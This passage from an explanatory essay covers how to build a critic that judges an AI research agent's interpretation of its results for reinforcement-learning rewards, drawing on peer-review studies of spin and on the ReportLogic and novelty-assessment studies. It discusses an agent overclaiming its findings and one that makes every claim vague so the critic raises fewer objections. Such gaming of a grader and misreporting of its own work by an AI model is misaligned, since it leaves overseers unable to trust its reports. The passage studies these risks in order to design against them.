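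| What did the report leave out? | Ordinary fine-tuning with the same amount of computing, and any other benchmarks the agent tried | The missing comparison, and a log of every test the agent ran |

Asking what would change the conclusion filters out objections that no result could answer. The objection that a gain "may not really be reasoning" could be made about almost any paper, so it is useful only if the critic can name a test that would settle it. Some of the interpretation then becomes checkable. If the critic asks for ten repeated runs on AIME, for example, a program can carry them out. The critic still needs to know how much AIME scores vary, however.

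### Reviewers who look for spin

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a US funder of health research, does something similar with human reviewers. It must publish a final report on every project it funds, and its reviewers and editors try to ensure that authors present results objectively and interpret them appropriately. *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports* (Mayo-Wilson, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) examined the comments on 64 of these reports.

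Reviewers or editors identified spin in 55 of the reports. They objected to selective or overly positive reporting in 46 reports, to inappropriate interpretation in 40, to extrapolation in 15 and to causal claims in 5. The last number may be low because many of the projects were randomised trials, which can support causal claims.

Authors addressed the comments on 47 of the 55 reports, changing the text of 38 and defending the other 9 with reasons that the editors accepted. Even experts can be mistaken when they criticize an interpretation. In one case, reviewers suspected that another variable was distorting a result, and an author replied that the variable was part of the causal path, so treating it as a distortion would be wrong.

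Crediting the reviewers with changes that authors made at their request is reasonable, but the study has no control group and did not measure how much spin remained. The figure of 55 out of 64 is not a detection rate, because nobody counted the spin that reviewers missed. In Lazarus and colleagues' study, reviewers missed spin in most papers. The first author, who rated some of the reports, was also an associate editor at PCORI.

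A randomised trial gave a less encouraging result. *Suboptimal reporting practices in biomedical research* (Ghannad, 2021) describes the trial, which tested an editorial intervention at the BMJ's publishing group to reduce spin in the conclusions of abstracts. The trial found no significant effect, and a summary in one of the group's journals calls it *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature*. Treating this result as proof that the intervention did nothing would be a form of spin.

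### Why the two results differ

Part of the difference comes from what the studies counted. One PCORI reviewer asked the authors to mention a possible source of bias in their abstract. They added it only to the discussion, but Mayo-Wilson and colleagues still counted the comment as addressed. That change would not have counted in Ghannad's trial, which looked at the abstract's conclusion. The trial also had to show an improvement over a comparison group, while the PCORI study only had to show that authors responded.

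Other trials suggest that the kind of criticism matters too. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) pooled randomised trials at medical journals and found that training did not improve reviews. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) analysed ten trials and also found little or no effect on review quality, though trained reviewers found slightly more planted errors.

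Reminders did not help either. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, emailed reviewers a list of ten items that authors often report badly and asked them to check each one. They tested this twice, once with papers reporting the results of medical trials and once with papers describing plans for such trials. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, instead had an expert read each manuscript and write specific requests to its authors.

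| Source | What the journal added | Measure | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | Training for reviewers | Planted errors found, out of 9 | 3.25 | 2.7 |
| Speich and colleagues | Reminders, papers with results | Items reported adequately | 69.3% | 66.6% |
| Speich and colleagues | Reminders, papers with plans | Items reported adequately | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Blanco and colleagues | An expert's specific requests | Items reported adequately, out of 8 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

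Only the specific requests made a large difference. That trial had just 24 manuscripts, and it measured whether authors reported necessary details, not whether they interpreted their results well. Bruce and colleagues also found that adding a statistical reviewer improved manuscripts by 0.58 standard deviations, in two small trials at one Spanish journal. Such a reviewer would probably notice at least one of the agent's faults, drawing a conclusion that one run on thirty problems can't support.

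PCORI's reviewers also commented on particular statements. Authors had good reason to respond, because PCORI can't reject a report, so an editor keeps sending it back until it meets minimum standards. In several cases where PCORI and the authors could not agree, PCORI published a statement disagreeing with their findings or interpretation.

This pressure seems to matter, judging by journal articles from the same projects. PCORI's comments on spin could have applied to 44 of these articles, and 27 contained the same spin. The share was 63% among articles accepted before the authors received the comments and 58% among those accepted afterwards. Some of the later articles may already have been under review, but there is no sign that authors applied the criticism where PCORI couldn't insist on it.

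Journals can also insist on changes to a paper's interpretation. According to HealthDay (2025), Christos Kotanidis and colleagues compared the abstracts of 496 trial reports submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* with the versions that it or other journals published. The conclusion changed most often. In five leading general medical journals, 72% of abstracts improved in at least one respect, compared with 48% in other journals.

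### Criteria written for the report at hand

Specific criteria also seem to help people who grade AI-written reports. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) asked experts which of two reports on the same question had better logic. The experts worked without criteria, with general definitions of eight qualities, or with criteria that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for those two reports. The tailored criteria included a question about each quality, pointers to passages to inspect, and examples of good and bad reasoning.

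| Criteria | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 0.37 |
| General definitions | 78.7% | 0.67 |
| Written for the two reports | 81.7% | 0.71 |

Most of the improvement came from having any criteria, so a fixed list like the four questions may provide much of the benefit. Kappa also overstates the improvement. The figures imply that agreement expected by chance fell from about 53% to 36% when experts got general definitions, presumably because they spread their answers more evenly. Model judges also agreed with the experts most when they had tailored criteria and least when they had none.

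With tailored criteria, the experts agreed well on whether the evidence was sufficient (a kappa of 0.78) and much less on whether a report was consistent with itself (0.42). This contradicts the premise that graders agree more about checkable components, since anyone can compare two statements for consistency. However, kappa may be low here only because few of the reports contradicted themselves.

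Tailored criteria can also make graders agree for the wrong reason. If Claude doesn't point to the overclaim in an abstract, all the experts may overlook it. A developer who uses this method should therefore plant some overclaims and check whether the criteria lead graders to them.

Zhao and colleagues also damaged the logic of some reports and tested whether judges preferred the damaged version. OpenAI's o3 preferred it relatively often when the damage was a missing link between evidence and conclusion. The researchers suspect that models trained to reason fill in such gaps themselves. A critic that does this might think of a good argument for the agent's conclusion and credit the agent with it. Requiring the critic to quote the passage that contains the argument might prevent this.

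### Novelty as a separate task

Finding what a report left out often requires reading other papers. In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025) built a system that assesses only novelty. It collects the papers a submission cites, searches for others it should perhaps have cited, and picks the twenty most relevant. GPT-4.1 then compares each claimed contribution with those papers.

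On 182 submissions to ICLR 2025, the system reached the same conclusion about novelty as human reviewers 75.3% of the time, while pairs of human reviewers agreed 62.8% of the time. With a simple prompt, agreement with human reviewers was 24.7%, and better instructions alone raised it to 71.5%. The instructions told the model, for example, to check each submission's account of earlier work instead of accepting it. This supports the suspicion that models neglect novelty partly because their instructions don't explain how to judge it.

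The design of the comparison somewhat favours the system. Afzal and colleagues based their instructions on reviews of the same 182 papers, and GPT-4.1 also summarised the human reviews and judged whether the conclusions matched. In a smaller test, three doctoral students preferred the system's assessments to human ones in 36% of comparisons and called 41% ties.

When the system disagreed with human reviewers, it was usually too generous. Its verdict was more positive than theirs for 16.3% of papers and more negative for 3.0%. If the agent claimed that its training method was new, the system would be more likely to accept a false claim than to wrongly dispute a true one.

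### Invented objections

A critic who has to find other explanations can always think of some. No published study seems to have measured how often a model objects to sound conclusions when it criticises only the interpretation. The nearest figures come from Kim and colleagues' study, where scientists judged 14% to 18% of the AI reviewers' criticisms incorrect.

If a critic makes five objections to every report and each has an independent 15% chance of being wrong, about 56% of reports (1 − 0.85⁵) will receive at least one mistaken objection. A developer can reduce this share by letting the critic answer "no serious objection" and by counting only objections that would change a main claim.

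Measuring false alarms requires reports whose conclusions are known to be sound. Experimenters could run a training method with hundreds of seeds, write one report that claims exactly what the results support and another that claims too much, and give both to the critic. If the critic objects to both equally often, its objections don't help distinguish sound reports from overclaiming ones, however many overclaims it catches.

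### Ways to put the critique into a reward

A developer can add the critic's verdict to the other marks, use it to cap the total, or treat it as a separate score. Suppose the agent writes four reports, graded on the rubric with eight checkable and two interpretive items. Reports A, B and C overclaim and fail both interpretive items, while D passes both but has more faults in its numbers.

The last three columns show each report's advantage, which determines how strongly GRPO reinforces or discourages it. The cap limits any overclaiming report to 0.5. The separate scores are on the same scale and have equal weights.

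| Report | Checkable items met | Total | Points added up | Cap | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.8 | +1.22 | −0.50 | +0.33 |
| B | 7 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.06 |
| C | 6 | 0.6 | −1.22 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| D | 5 | 0.7 | 0 | +1.50 | +0.17 |

When the points are added up, training reinforces A and ignores D, the only report with a sound conclusion. The cap reverses this, but it makes the update depend heavily on the critic. If the critic misses the overclaim in A, A's advantage rises to +1.17 and D's falls to +0.50. If the critic wrongly objects to D, all four reports score 0.5 and the agent learns nothing, even about its numbers. The same happens whenever every report in a group overclaims and would otherwise score above the cap.

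With separate scores, a mistaken objection does less damage because the agent can still learn from the checkable items. But good numbers can also make up for a bad conclusion, as they do for A. Giving the critique three-quarters of the weight would lower A's advantage to −0.08 and raise D's to +0.83, but it would also increase the effect of the critic's mistakes.

Developers can also use the critique only to test the agent, not to reward it. The agent then has no incentive to satisfy the critic without improving, but it also gets no training signal for interpretation. This is sensible until someone has measured how often the critic is right.

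### Sending disputes to a person

PCORI's procedure also suggests letting the agent answer each objection and having a person decide the points still in dispute. If the agent replies that it ran ten seeds and that the critic overlooked the appendix, a person can settle that quickly. Disputes about whether one contest is enough to show better "reasoning" take longer, and two experts may decide them differently.

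Blanco and colleagues' expert needed an average of 87 minutes per manuscript. At that rate, checking 2,400 disputed reports from a training run of 8,000 would take about 3,500 hours. Checking a random sample of 100 would take 145 hours and could show how often the critic's objections are valid. The sample should also include reports the critic did not object to, because they may contain overclaims that the critic missed.

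Human review becomes more important as the agent improves. Suppose the critic objects to 70% of overclaiming reports and 20% of sound ones. If half of the reports overclaim, 78% of the objections are justified. If only a tenth do, the figure falls to 28%, even though the critic is no worse than before.

### Reports that hedge everything

Mistaken objections are more harmful when they aren't random. If the critic tends to object to any firm statement, the agent can avoid criticism by saying very little. Suppose the same critic objects to only 2% of vague reports, and each objection lowers the agent's score by 0.5 points. An agent that replaces overclaims with firm, accurate claims gains 0.25 points per report on average. If it then makes those accurate claims vague, it gains another 0.09.

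Human authors sometimes avoid criticism in a similar way. When PCORI reviewers questioned how one group of authors had interpreted differences too small to matter to patients, the authors removed those results from their conclusions. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues describe this as peer review encouraging spin, because readers of the conclusions would no longer learn about the unimpressive results.

Zhao and colleagues' tests offer some reassurance about hedging. When they changed a report's surface without changing its logic, extra length swayed judges most consistently and altered qualifiers swayed them least. But the judges compared finished reports, none of which came from an agent trained against those judges.

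For vagueness to lower a report's score, the reward has to deduct more than 0.09 points when the report claims less than its evidence supports. The agent's report would then lose points for claiming too much if it said "the method improves reasoning", and for saying less than the agent knows if it said "the method may have some effect". It could earn full marks by stating that the model solved one more problem in a single run, and that more runs are needed to tell whether the method helped.
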